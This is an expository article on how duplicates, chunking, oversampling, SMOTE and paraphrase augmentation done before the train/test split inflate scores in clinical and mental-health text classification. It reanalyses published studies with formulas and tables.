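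Deleting all repeated text is not a good remedy. When Landi and colleagues did this to a set of notes labelled by smoking status, the notes became 96 percent shorter. The F1 of GatorTron, a language model trained on clinical text, fell from 0.648 to 0.437, probably because the deleted passages included most mentions of smoking. *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks* reports that less drastic removal of redundancy from hospital notes usually did little damage to predictions and sometimes improved them. These experiments tested how repetition affects a model's learning, not whether copies of test notes in the training set had inflated the score.

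### How often does a random split separate copies?

Suppose that a text occurs *g* times in a dataset and that a researcher assigns each record to training with probability *t*. Take one copy that ended up in the test set. Each of the other *g* − 1 copies has a probability of 1 − *t* of missing the training set, so the probability that all of them miss it is (1 − *t*) multiplied by itself *g* − 1 times. The probability that at least one copy is in training is therefore

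$$P = 1-(1-t)^{g-1}$$

| Share of records in training | Pair (*g* = 2) | Triple (*g* = 3) | Five copies (*g* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

The formula is slightly inexact for most real splits, which fix the number of training records in advance. If 80 of 100 records go to training, the chance that a test record's duplicate is among them is 80.8 percent, not 80. The difference is negligible in datasets of thousands of records.

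An 80 percent training split separates only 32 percent of pairs, but 80 percent of the paired records in the test set have their partner in training. Another 64 percent of pairs fall entirely in training and contribute no test records, and the remaining 4 percent fall entirely in the test set. Out of 100 pairs, the test set therefore receives 40 records on average, of which 32 have a partner in training and 8 have a partner in the test set. The table also shows that a larger training share makes the problem worse, so ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90 percent of the data at a time, exposes more copies than a single split into halves.

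Among the San Diego notes with a near-duplicate, about 138,000 were in pairs and the other 166,000 were in larger groups. If 80 percent of all the notes were used for training, the formula predicts that about 18 percent of test notes would have a near-duplicate in the training set. That is far below the 93 percent needed to raise a model's accuracy from 85 to 99 percent. The true overlap is probably larger, because Gabriel and colleagues' program missed many of the less similar pairs in a validation check.

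### How a model uses a copy

The simplest case is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training record. Suppose the test note is "Seen 4 May for asthma review, chest clear" and the training set contains "Seen 3 May for asthma review, chest clear". Seven of the eight words match, so the cosine similarity on word counts is 7/8, or 0.875. Unless another training note is closer, the classifier copies the label of the 3 May note. If both notes are about the same man and the label is his blood group, the copied label will be correct even though neither note mentions blood group.

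A neural network can memorize the labels of individual training texts, even though it has no list of those texts to search. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the training labels. In the process, a large network can learn to associate an unusual combination of words with the label of the one text that contained it. When the same combination appears in the test set, the network gives the same label.

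Mu and colleagues looked for the effect of duplicates in five datasets of social-media rumours. Their models correctly classified about 99 percent of the test posts that had an exact duplicate in the training data and more than 90 percent of those with a near-duplicate. Overall accuracy on two of the five datasets was only 61 and 63 percent. A gap this large is hard to explain without memorization, though some of the duplicated posts may have been easy to classify anyway.

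A copy raises the score only if it has the same label. Mu and colleagues also found identical tweets with different labels, such as one that annotators marked once as neutral towards a politician and once as against. A model that memorizes the training copy of such a tweet will get the test copy wrong. Conflicting labels can therefore hide part of the leakage by lowering the score that other copies raise.

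### Scores for similar and dissimilar test texts

In 2021, Elangovan and colleagues studied the effect of overlap in five public datasets, none of which contains patient records. Four contain scientific or patent text about proteins, genes and chemicals, and the fifth contains film reviews.

For each test text, Elangovan and colleagues found the training text with the highest cosine similarity, based on word counts that ignored very common words. They averaged these highest similarities to measure the overlap between the test and training sets. They then repeated the calculation with runs of two and three words, which take word order into account.

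Elangovan and colleagues' clearest result comes from AIMed, a collection of sentences about proteins. A model has to decide whether two marked proteins in a sentence interact. A sentence that names several proteins appears several times, with a different pair marked each time, so a random split often puts nearly identical records in both the training and test sets. AIMed has no official test set, and earlier studies used ten-fold cross-validation. Elangovan and colleagues compared random folds with folds that kept all sentences from the same document together. They tested BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical articles, and two other neural networks.

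| | Random folds | Documents kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Average best match, single words | 97.0 | 67.1 |
| Average best match, runs of three words | 73.2 | 20.8 |
| F1, BioBERT | 77.9 | 64.4 |
| F1, BiLSTM network | 71.7 | 58.7 |
| F1, convolutional network | 69.9 | 56.1 |

All three models lost between 13 and 14 points. The models and labels were the same in both columns, so the split must account for most of the difference. Duplicates may not have caused all of it, because sentences from one document also share a topic and an author's style. Near-identical records in AIMed can also have different labels, since one pair of proteins in a sentence may interact while another does not. This may be one reason even the leaky scores stayed far below 100.

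For the other four datasets, Elangovan and colleagues kept the split unchanged and sorted the test texts into bins by their similarity to the closest training text. They then scored a BERT model on each bin.

| Dataset and measure | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMU, chemical names in patents (F1) | no texts | 85.6 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| BC2GM, gene names (F1) | 74.5 | 82.4 | 87.1 | 78.5 |
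| BC3ACT, texts on protein interactions (F1) | 56.4 | 59.9 | 63.0 | almost no texts |
| BC3ACT (accuracy) | 85.8 | 78.8 | 77.5 | almost no texts |
| SST2, film reviews (accuracy) | 85.0 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 96.8 |

The results for chemical names fit the expected pattern, but the other results fit it less well. For gene names, F1 drops in the top bin, where exact copies should have helped most. That bin contains only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences. Much of the drop comes from six sentences that also occur word for word in the training data. The model still failed to find all the gene names in them, apparently because it had not learned those sentences well during training. With four bins of equal size instead, F1 rose steadily from 75.4 to 85.9.

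On BC3ACT, F1 rises with similarity while accuracy falls. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the mix of classes may be the cause. Half of the training texts are positive (they concern protein interactions), but only about one in six test texts is, and the positive ones resemble the training set more closely. Calculated roughly from the published precision and recall, the share of positive texts rises from 11 percent in the lowest-similarity bin to 18 percent in the next, which by itself tends to raise F1. By the same calculation, the model wrongly flags about 14 percent of the negative texts in the lowest bin and 23 percent in the next. Negative texts that resemble the training set seem to be harder for this model to classify, perhaps because they use the same vocabulary as the positive ones.

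Hardly any BC3ACT test texts closely match a training text, so the results provide little evidence about copies. They do show a weakness of the binning method, because texts in different bins can differ in more than their similarity to the training set. A common, simply worded sentence may have a close match in training and also be easy to classify. The film reviews are another reason for some caution, because accuracy stayed between 92.8 and 94.1 percent across bins of equal size. The AIMed comparison is stronger evidence because it changes the split and scores the models on the same collection.

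### Duplicates in social-media datasets

Mu and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the copies and training again. They collected 20 datasets of posts from Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo, for tasks such as detecting offensive language, rumours and sarcasm. Eighteen contained exact duplicates. To find near-duplicates, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one post into another, with a threshold of 20 edits.

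The researchers trained BERT-type models on 80 percent of each of 19 datasets, having excluded a 20th that was incomplete, and tested them on the rest. They then trained the models again after deleting every training post that was identical to a test post, and a third time after also deleting near-duplicates of test posts. The test set never changed, so any difference in the score came from the training data.

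Mu and colleagues report that duplicates had inflated the score on 14 of the 19 datasets. The largest effect was on Twitter 16, a set of 818 posts about rumours, where F1 fell from 62.6 to 51.9 without exact duplicates and to 43.0 without near-duplicates. Most other changes were small. Removing exact duplicates made a statistically significant difference on only five datasets, and the score rose on a few, such as HatEval'19, a hate-speech dataset where F1 went from 78.2 to 80.4.

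The study also reports that removing duplicates changed the ranking of models on 17 of the 19 datasets. These models were five saved versions of the same network from the last five rounds of training, not competing methods. Their scores often differed by only a few tenths of a point, so chance could easily reorder them. The ranking changed even on P-Stance, a set of political tweets with only three exact duplicates among 21,574 posts. The result is therefore weak evidence that duplicates have distorted published comparisons between methods.

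CovidVaxx, the only dataset clearly about health, contains 2,792 tweets labelled as for, against or neutral towards COVID-19 vaccination. The trained model's F1 fell from 80.7 to 79.2 without exact duplicates and to 79.0 without near-duplicates, and both drops were statistically significant. Mu and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4o, without training it on any of the tweets, and it scored an F1 of 77.6. Removing copies and near-copies of the test tweets from the training set therefore reduced the trained model's lead over GPT-4o from 3.1 points to 1.4.

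## What goes wrong when texts are cut up or oversampled before the split?

Duplicates that hospitals and forum users create by accident are usually too few to lift a score close to 100 percent, but researchers can create far more overlap while preparing the data. Chunking cuts a long text into shorter pieces that the model classifies separately, which helps because many BERT-type models can read only 512 tokens at a time. Oversampling adds records to rare classes, which helps because a class with a handful of examples is hard to learn. Both are common steps, but they risk creating overlap when researchers do them before separating the training and test data.

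### One long post, prepared in two orders

Suppose a man writes a 640-word post in a schizophrenia forum about hearing a dead neighbour's voice through his kitchen wall. A researcher cuts the post into 256-word chunks, with consecutive chunks overlapping by 64 words. Chunk A covers words 1 to 256, chunk B covers words 193 to 448, and chunk C covers words 385 to 640. Because the forum is small, the researcher copies its chunks until there are five of each.

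| Step | Faulty order | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut the post into A, B and C | Assign the whole post to training or test |
| 2 | Copy the chunks until there are 15 records | Cut the post into A, B and C |
| 3 | Assign each record to training (80%) or test (20%) by chance | Copy the chunks only if the post is in training |
| 4 | Test on about three of the 15 records, with the other 12 in training | If the post is in the test set, combine the model's answers for A, B and C into one label |

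When texts are cut up and oversampled before the split, a copy of chunk A in the test set has a 99.8 percent chance of having an identical copy in the training set. Even without oversampling, there would be a 96 percent chance that chunk B or C is in the training set.

These related chunks matter because each one inherits the label of its post, whatever the chunk is about. Chunk C might describe only bus fares and a quarrel with a landlord, so a model that had never seen the post would have to guess. A model trained on chunk B has already seen the first 64 words of C, and perhaps the landlord's name, together with the label "schizophrenia". A search for near-duplicates would probably miss the overlap, because B and C share only 60 of their 444 distinct five-word shingles. That is a Jaccard similarity of 0.14, and the usual thresholds are 0.7 or higher.

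### How SMOTE can carry a test record into training

SMOTE treats each text as a vector and calculates a new record as

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x_{\text{neighbour}} - x), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

Here *x* is a record from a rare class, the neighbour is one of the most similar records of the same class, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The new record lies on the straight line from *x* (when *u* is 0) to the neighbour (when *u* is 1).

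For example, suppose *x* has a weight of 0.2 for "voices" and 0.6 for "tablets", and its neighbour has 0.6 and 0.2. If *u* is 0.75, the new record has weights of 0.5 and 0.3. If a random split puts the neighbour in the test set and the new record in the training set, the training set contains a record that has the same label as the test record and lies three-quarters of the way from *x* to it. On average, a synthetic record lies halfway between its two parents.

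The split can also put a synthetic record in the test set and both its parents in the training set. A linear classifier adds up one weight per word for each class, so the synthetic record's score is a weighted average of its parents' scores. If the classifier labels both parents correctly, it must label the synthetic record correctly too. This leakage can therefore raise the test accuracy of even a model with little capacity to memorize.

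The effect is extreme in very small classes. In Pottipati and Polamreddy's collection, SMOTE would have to create 1,099 synthetic records to bring the six hospice reports up to the 1,105 for surgery. It normally blends a report with one of its five nearest neighbours, which in a class of six are all the other reports. The six reports form 15 pairs, each of which would produce about 73 synthetic records. After a random split, more than 99 percent of the hospice records in the test set would be blends of the same six reports, with dozens of similar blends in the training set.

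A synthetic vector has no wording, so a search for repeated phrases can't find it. Methods that create sentences, such as swapping synonyms, cause the same problem if researchers use them before the split.

### The two orders compared on Reddit posts

Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, measured how the faulty order affects a score. They used a public collection of 701,783 Reddit posts from six forums: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, schizophrenia and a general forum on mental illness. They kept only posts of at least 500 words, and the task was to identify which forum each post came from.

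In the faulty version, they cut the posts into chunks, copied chunks from the smaller forums at random until all classes were equal in size, and then split the chunks. In the corrected version, they assigned 80 percent of the posts to training before cutting them into chunks, and copied chunks only within the training set. Each post kept an identification number, so they could check that no post was in both the training and test sets. They averaged the model's answers across all chunks of each test post.

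| Model | Macro-F1, faulty order | Macro-F1, correct order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 | −0.290 |
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | 0.834 | 0.633 | −0.201 |
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 | −0.028 |

Hammad and Rababah describe the scores under the faulty order as nearly perfect for all models, but their figures support this only for XGBoost.

The forum sizes show how much overlap the copying must have created. In a version of the data without the general forum, the test set had 2,909 posts about borderline personality disorder, 182 about bipolar disorder and 67 about schizophrenia. If posts from each forum yield a similar number of chunks, balancing the classes requires an average of at least 43 copies of each schizophrenia chunk and 16 of each bipolar chunk. Almost every test chunk from these two forums would then have an identical copy in training.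 For anxiety and depression, with about two and a half copies per chunk, more than four in five test chunks would still have one. Chunks about borderline personality disorder may not have been copied, but many in the test set had another piece of the same post in training, because fixed-length cutting produced an average of 2.16 chunks per post.

Macro-F1 makes the effect larger because it weights the smallest forum as much as the largest. With five forums and the split done before oversampling, XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.92 for borderline personality disorder but only 0.54 for schizophrenia. The classes that researchers oversample most are also the ones where memorized copies can raise the score most.

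Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Copying before the split also gives rare forums a larger share of the test set, which tends to raise their precision because there are proportionally fewer posts from other forums to mistake for theirs. The small change for logistic regression suggests this effect was limited, though Hammad and Rababah did not measure it separately.

The drop was also much larger than the gain from the method the study set out to test. This method selects passages with many symptom-related terms. The list of 354 terms came only from the training posts and excluded the names of disorders. On the five-forum task, the method raised the macro-F1 of MentalBERT, a BERT model pretrained on mental-health posts, from 0.767 to 0.790. Those were the study's best results without leakage. The improvement of 0.023 was statistically significant, but the faulty order had added more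 than twelve times as much to XGBoost's score.

Scores for five forums and scores for six are not directly comparable, because leaving out the general forum makes the task easier. Its posts resemble those from the other forums, and its F1 was only about 0.48.

### Why models that memorize more gain more

All three models in the table use word weights, but they differ in how closely they can fit individual texts. Logistic regression gives every word or two-word phrase a weight for each forum and adds the weights up. Its training normally includes a penalty for large weights, so a phrase from a single post has little influence. A linear SVM also adds weights, but its training depends mostly on the texts that are hardest to separate and often fits them more closely. XGBoost builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. One tree might check for "kitchen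 wall" and then "landlord", a combination that could single out one man's post.

Such a combination helps only when the test set contains a copy of the post, and oversampling makes the model more likely to learn the combination. A chunk that occurs 43 times in the training set is counted 43 times in the training error, so training adjusts the model more strongly to fit it.

This explanation fits the order of the three drops, but Hammad and Rababah did not test memorization directly. Roth's experiments on tabular data provide some independent support, because copied records had a larger effect on models with more capacity to fit individual records.

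Leakage distorts comparisons between models as well as their scores. Under the faulty order, XGBoost led logistic regression by 0.274. Correcting the order reduced the lead to 0.012, a difference that could easily be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval around XGBoost's score for one five-forum result was 0.053 wide. XGBoost stayed first, but logistic regression moved from last place to second, ahead of the SVM.

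Even the new ranking of logistic regression and the SVM depends on how researchers prepare the text. On the five-forum task, logistic regression scored higher when both models received fixed-length chunks (0.722 against 0.693), but the SVM was well ahead with full posts (0.745 against 0.636).

Chunking texts before the split can also make chunking look more useful than it is, because every extra chunk is another chance for overlap between the training and test sets. In Hammad and Rababah's corrected tests, fixed-length chunks gave better results than full posts for three of six models and worse results for the rest. TextCNN, a neural network that detects short runs of adjacent words, fell from 0.702 with full posts to 0.540 with chunks. A team that chunked before splitting might have adopted chunking for all six models.

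### A check from a heart-disease study

Oversampling before the split has also produced scores near 100 percent in tables of patient data. In *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported 99 percent accuracy in identifying heart disease from a US health survey. The study's best model was a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the two most similar records.

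The original researchers had balanced the classes with SMOTE-ENN before they split the data. This method adds synthetic records, then deletes records whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label. It increased the dataset from 306,939 to 472,485 records. Eltawil and colleagues rebuilt the faulty procedure, then repeated it with SMOTE-ENN applied only to the training data. They also tried undersampling, which balances the training set by discarding records from the common class.

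| Model (accuracy) | As published | Faulty order, rebuilt | SMOTE-ENN on training data only | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier ranked first in the published results but third with corrected SMOTE-ENN and last with undersampling. It also ranked third when Eltawil and colleagues rebuilt the faulty version, and they do not explain why they could not reproduce the 0.99.

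Memorization alone can't explain these results. Logistic regression lost 17 points between the rebuilt faulty version and the corrected one, more than the 15 lost by the nearest-neighbour classifier. The SMOTE formula shows that linear models can also benefit from synthetic test records. The second step made the faulty test easier too, because it deleted hard cases that could otherwise have ended up in the test set. If SMOTE made the two classes equal, as it normally does, this step removed roughly 90,000 records, many of them such cases.

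The balance of the test set changed too. Only about 8 percent of the original records are positive, so a program that always predicted "no heart disease" would be 92 percent accurate on an untouched test set. All the corrected models scored lower than that, although they may still be more useful because they identify some patients with the disease. The fall from 0.92 to 0.77 therefore reflects both the removal of leakage and the return to a harder, less balanced test set. Macro-F1 on one fixed set of real records would have given a clearer comparison.

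A similar problem appears among the migraine studies re-evaluated in *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026). These studies used the same 400 patients and reported accuracies of up to 99.7 percent with SMOTE, which at least one of them applied before the split. Without leakage or oversampling, the best of the earlier models reached a macro-F1 of 0.803. Some of the gap comes from the switch from accuracy to macro-F1, which gives the seven migraine types equal weight even though they ranged from 14 to 247 patients.

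### What went wrong on the MTSamples benchmark?

Barman and Barman (2026) also blame SMOTE for high scores on MTSamples, the collection of transcribed reports that many studies sort by specialty. In *CLiGNet*, they state that two earlier papers reported accuracies above 90 percent because they oversampled the data before splitting it. They trained several models without SMOTE on 4,966 reports in 40 specialties. Their best model, which combines a clinical version of BERT with a network of related specialties, had an accuracy of 0.362 and a macro-F1 of 0.279. They conclude that the task is much harder than earlier results suggested.

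The earlier papers do not support such a direct comparison. In one of them, *Clinical Text Classification with Word Representation Features and Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), Almazaydeh, Abuhelaleh and colleagues excluded the rarest specialties and classified 4,324 reports into the remaining 20. A nearest-neighbour classifier, trained on 75 percent of the data and tested on the other 25 percent, was 92 percent accurate. The paper does not mention SMOTE or any other oversampling.

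By Barman and Barman's own account, the other paper dealt with a different task, binary sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), and reported an accuracy of 0.94. They attribute it to Pratiyush Guleria in their reference list but to Kumar and Raman in the text. In the introduction to *CLiGNet*, they state that both papers applied SMOTE before splitting, but in a later section they claim only that the papers' procedures did not guard against this. In the conclusion, they compare the new macro-F1 of 0.279 with a "previously reported 0.98", which matches neither paper's accuracy as they describe it.

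The comparison is therefore not like for like and cannot show how much SMOTE raised the earlier scores. Pottipati and Polamreddy provide better evidence because they used the same kind of reports before and after SMOTE.

### Reports with more than one specialty

MTSamples also lists many reports more than once, which affects all these results. The file that Barman and Barman used has 4,999 rows, but Posada, Rueckert and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings*, counted only 2,358 distinct samples. A report on a knee operation, for example, may appear under both surgery and orthopedics. Even after Posada and colleagues removed general categories such as discharge summaries, each report had one to four specialties, with an average of two.

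As with Mu and colleagues' conflicting tweets, a model that memorizes the "surgery" copy in training will mislabel the "orthopedic" copy in the test set. Removing the training copy doesn't solve the problem, because there is no way to tell from the text which of the two labels the test row has.

These conflicts limit the accuracy of any ordinary model. A model that receives only the text will give identical copies the same answer, which can match only one of them if each copy has a different specialty. With 2,358 distinct texts in 4,999 rows, the highest accuracy to expect is 2,358 / 4,999, or about 47 percent. A model could beat this only by chance or by working out which label the split had held back.

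The calculation assumes that no text appears twice under the same specialty, and the published counts support this. Posada and colleagues found surgery among the labels of 52.46 percent of their 2,074 cleaned reports, or 1,088 texts. Almazaydeh and colleagues list 1,088 rows for surgery. The two papers also agree on the number of cardiovascular (371) and orthopedic (355) reports.

Barman and Barman's accuracy of 36.2 percent is therefore about three-quarters of the practical maximum. Much of the difficulty they attribute to the task comes from how the file lists its labels. Their most common errors fit this explanation. One version of their model labelled 16 of 23 urology reports as surgery and 26 of 39 general medicine reports as consultations. Barman and Barman attribute such errors to similar vocabulary, but some of these reports may appear in the file under both headings.

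The 92 percent reported by Almazaydeh and colleagues is harder to understand. Their 4,324 rows can contain at most 2,358 different texts, which limits the expected accuracy to about 55 percent. Oversampling before the split could raise a score above this limit. Surgery makes up 22 percent of the original rows but would make up only 5 percent once the 20 classes were balanced, so a model could get many surgery rows wrong and lose little overall accuracy. But nothing in the paper shows that this happened, and its description of the method does not explain the score.

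Barman and Barman's benchmark almost certainly has texts that appear in both the training and test sets, although they describe it as free of leakage. They split the rows at random within each specialty, with 70 percent for training, and mention no removal of duplicates. A test report that appears twice in the file has a 70 percent chance of having its other copy in training. For one that appears three times, the chance that at least one other copy is in training is 91 percent. Since the copies have different labels, this overlap probably lowered the accuracy.

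Some of the comparison models were also weak. Logistic regression was only 10.5 percent accurate and another SVM 15.2 percent, while always answering "surgery" would have been 21.9 percent accurate. The macro-F1 is uncertain too, because many specialties have very few test reports. Autopsy scored best, with an F1 of 1.0. Posada and colleagues' percentages imply that the collection has only eight autopsy reports, five of which contain the word "autopsy". Six of the eight were in Barman and Barman's training set, so at most two were available for testing.

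Posada and colleagues avoided the conflicting labels by keeping one copy of each report and allowing it to have several specialties. They also used models without training them on MTSamples. Their best model compared each report with the names of the specialties and reached an AUC of 0.89 on a simplified version with the ten most common specialties and an "other" category. That AUC can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 36 or 92 percent, but neither duplicate rows nor oversampling could have raised it.

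## Why do paraphrased copies of test texts escape duplicate checks?

Like oversampling, augmentation enlarges small classes, and it creates the same kind of overlap when researchers do it before the split. The copies are harder to find because a program has changed some words in each one. Most searches for near-duplicates compare runs of consecutive words, and a single changed word breaks every run that contains it.

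### How few changes hide a copy

A text of 100 words has 96 five-word shingles, because a run of five can start at any of the first 96 words. If a program replaces "doctor" with "physician" in the middle of the text, the altered text loses the five shingles that contained "doctor" and gains five new ones. The two texts then share 91 of 101 distinct shingles, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.90.

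Every further swap breaks another five shingles if it is at least five words away from the others. For a text with *s* shingles and *k* such swaps, the similarity is

$$J = \frac{s-5k}{s+5k}$$

The table applies this to the 100-word text. Its last column gives the cosine similarity between word counts, assuming for simplicity that no word occurs twice.

| Words swapped | Shingles shared | Distinct shingles in both texts | Jaccard similarity | Cosine similarity |
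|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 101 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 86 | 106 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 81 | 111 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 71 | 121 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 46 | 146 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

At the common threshold of 0.8, a check catches the copy with two swaps but misses the one with three, although both keep the original's meaning and label. Setting the similarity to 0.8 in the formula gives *k* = *s*/45, so a copy escapes once it has more than about one swap per 45 words. A 589-word report, the average length on MTSamples, has a similarity of exactly 0.80 after 13 swaps.

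Deleting words has nearly the same effect, and three isolated deletions lower the similarity of the 100-word text to 0.75. Changes close together lower it less. Two neighbouring words appear in only six different shingles, so replacing both leaves a similarity of 0.88.

Two altered versions of the same text differ more from each other than from the original. If each has two swaps in different places, each has a similarity of 0.81 to the original, but their similarity to each other is only 0.66. A check could therefore miss the link if the training set contains one version but not the original, and the test set contains the other version.

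Lowering the threshold enough to catch paraphrased copies can also flag notes about different patients. A check would need a threshold of about 0.3 to catch a 100-word copy with ten words swapped, but two notes about different patients would score 0.33 if half of each were the same template text.

Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, measured how alike real copies are. Their research assistants grouped front-page articles from old American newspapers by the original report they came from. The copies differed because editors had shortened them and scanning software had misread some letters. In the test set, pairs of copies had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23 on five-word shingles, and 19 percent of pairs shared no run of ten words.

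Silcock and colleagues then tested how well different methods recovered the groups, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A method based on shared runs of words scored 75.0, even though they had tuned it on similar articles. A neural network they trained to recognize copies scored 91.5. These figures are for news, and augmented medical texts may be easier or harder to match.

### An audit of 262,276 mental-health records

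Boulila and colleagues measured how many altered copies a standard duplicate check misses in medical text. They had merged five public collections of mental-health posts and removed exact duplicates. A program made the altered copies by swapping synonyms and deleting random words, which brought three of the four classes up to fixed sizes.

The researchers then made an ordinary random split, with 80 percent of each class for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They checked the 26,228 test records in two ways. They used MinHash, a fast way to estimate Jaccard similarity, to flag every test record with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a training record. They also looked for test records that had a member of their lineage group in the training set.

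The first check flagged 29.1 percent of the test records, but 50.2 percent had a relative in training. The published counts also show how the two results overlap:

| | Flagged as near-duplicate | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative in training | 7,576 | 5,588 | 13,164 |
| No relative in training | 46 | 13,018 | 13,064 |
| Total | 7,622 | 18,606 | 26,228 |

Almost every test record that the MinHash search flagged had a related record in the training set, but the search found only 58 percent of the test records that had one. A team that deleted the flagged records would still have a test set in which 30.0 percent of the records were related to training records.

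The search missed 47 percent of the altered copies among the linked records, but only 16 percent of the originals. Based on the shingle arithmetic, this is probably because an original is one round of changes away from each of its copies, and any of them may be close enough to trigger the check. An altered copy is one round away from its original but two from the other copies.

The overlap differed greatly between classes:

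| Class | Original posts | Altered copies | Test records in random split | Share with a relative in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 5,210 | 34,790 | 4,000 | 99.5% |
| Depression | 16,209 | 43,791 | 6,000 | 94.7% |
| Schizophrenia | 500 | 34,500 | 3,500 | 100% |
| Suicidal ideation | 127,276 | 0 | 12,728 | 0% |

The schizophrenia class grew from 500 posts to 35,000 records, so the average lineage group had 70 records. A random split would almost certainly put records from a group that large in both the training and test sets. Depression posts had far fewer copies each, so a few of their test records had no record from the same group in training. The overall figure of 50.2 percent combines almost complete overlap in three classes with none in the fourth.

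### How the researchers traced copies to their originals

The merged file marked which records were altered copies but not which posts they came from, so Boulila and colleagues had to infer each copy's source. They took its parent to be the original post in the same class with the most similar word weights, measured by cosine similarity.

The median similarity between a copy and its best match was above 0.98 in every class, and only 9 of the 113,081 copies had a best match below 0.5. This fits the last column of the first table, where a text with ten swapped words still has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to its original.

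A close match does not prove that a post is the copy's true parent. If two people posted nearly the same text, or one person posted it twice with small edits, a copy of the first post might resemble the second more closely. Short posts are probably the most prone to this error, since a few swaps change a large share of their words. The method also always selects a parent, even if the true one is no longer in the file.

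Such errors can hardly have changed the 50.2 percent figure, because in a class with 70 records per post, almost any assignment of copies to parents would link nearly every test record to the training set. They matter more for the clean split that Boulila and colleagues built from the inferred groups, where a copy assigned to the wrong parent could end up in the training set while its true parent is in the test set. This could happen only if two very similar originals were on different sides of the split, and the researchers searched for such pairs separately. A comparison of learned features flagged 174 of the 22,380 test posts (0.78 percent) as close to an original training post. Removing these and the posts flagged by the shingle check left the main result unchanged to three decimal places.

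In each class, 99 percent of the copies in the random split had a cosine similarity of at least 0.83 to an original, so a search based on word weights might have caught nearly all of them, although it might also have flagged unrelated posts with similar vocabulary. Boulila and colleagues did not try this search on the random split, and they ran the learned-feature comparison only on the clean split. Their audit shows that a shingle check misses copies with swapped and deleted words. A paraphrase that shares few words with the original, such as one written by a language model, could also escape a word-weight search.

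### What the models scored without the overlap

For the clean split, Boulila and colleagues kept each lineage group on one side and used only original posts for validation and testing. Their best system before testing, which averages the answers of three BERT-type models, had a macro-F1 of 0.844 and an accuracy of 94.1 percent. The 12 individual models they trained were between 93.0 and 93.9 percent accurate.

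Those accuracies look high because 19,092 of the 22,380 test posts (85 percent) are about suicidal ideation. The scores for the separate classes are more informative:

| Class | Test posts | F1, three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 19,092 | 0.969 |
| Anxiety | 781 | 0.884 |
| Schizophrenia | 75 | 0.764 |
| Depression | 2,432 | 0.758 |

The schizophrenia score is uncertain because it is based on only 75 posts, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.686 to 0.836. The score also depends heavily on posts that name the condition. When the researchers masked condition names, the F1 for schizophrenia fell to 0.537 and the macro-F1 to 0.753. On the 55 percent of posts that never named a condition, the macro-F1 was 0.792.

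The study does not report how any model scored on the random split. Boulila and colleagues write in their discussion that the F1 for schizophrenia is close to 1 when altered copies are on both sides of the split, but show no experiment that produced this figure. The audit therefore measures how much overlap there was, but not how much it would have raised the scores.

Suppose a model correctly classified every linked record and 97 percent of the unlinked ones, nearly all of which are about suicidal ideation. Its accuracy on the random test set would be 0.502 × 100 + 0.498 × 97, or about 98.5 percent. The macro-F1 would probably rise much more than the accuracy, because linked records make up almost all of the other three classes.

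Even a measured score on the random split would not be directly comparable with the score on the clean split. Schizophrenia makes up 13 percent of the random test set but only 0.3 percent of the clean one, and precision tends to fall as a class gets rarer. A fairer experiment would test on the same original posts twice, first with their altered copies in the training set and then without them.

Augmentation was useful when it stayed within the training set. Boulila and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression model on the original training posts alone, and it had a macro-F1 of 0.489 on the clean test set. Adding altered copies of those posts to the training set raised the score to 0.748. Most of the gain came from schizophrenia, where the F1 rose from 0.06 to 0.68.

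### New wordings of familiar clinical questions

Research on clinical question answering has measured how much scores fall when models are no longer trained on the test wording. Elangovan and colleagues cite an analysis of three general question-answering datasets in which 28 to 34 percent of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set.

The main clinical dataset, *emrQA* (2018), contains over a million questions about hospital notes. Its developers turned doctors' questions into 680 templates with gaps for a drug, test or illness, then filled the gaps from notes that experts had already annotated. A physician linked each template to a logical form, a formal version of the question that a computer can process. Templates with the same logical form count as paraphrases, and each type of question has about seven.

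Two of these templates are "What is the current dose of" and "What is the dosage of", each followed by a drug name. If the name is one word, the first question has three five-word shingles and the second has two, with none in common. The shingle check that Boulila and colleagues used would treat the questions as unrelated.

emrQA trained models to translate questions into logical forms and tested them on two splits. The first was random, so the same template could appear in both the training and test sets with different drugs or illnesses. The second assigned each template to one set before filling in the drugs or illnesses.

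| Method | Random split | Test wordings absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the identical template | 31.6% | 0.3% |
| Find the template with the most similar vector | 32.0% | 26.3% |
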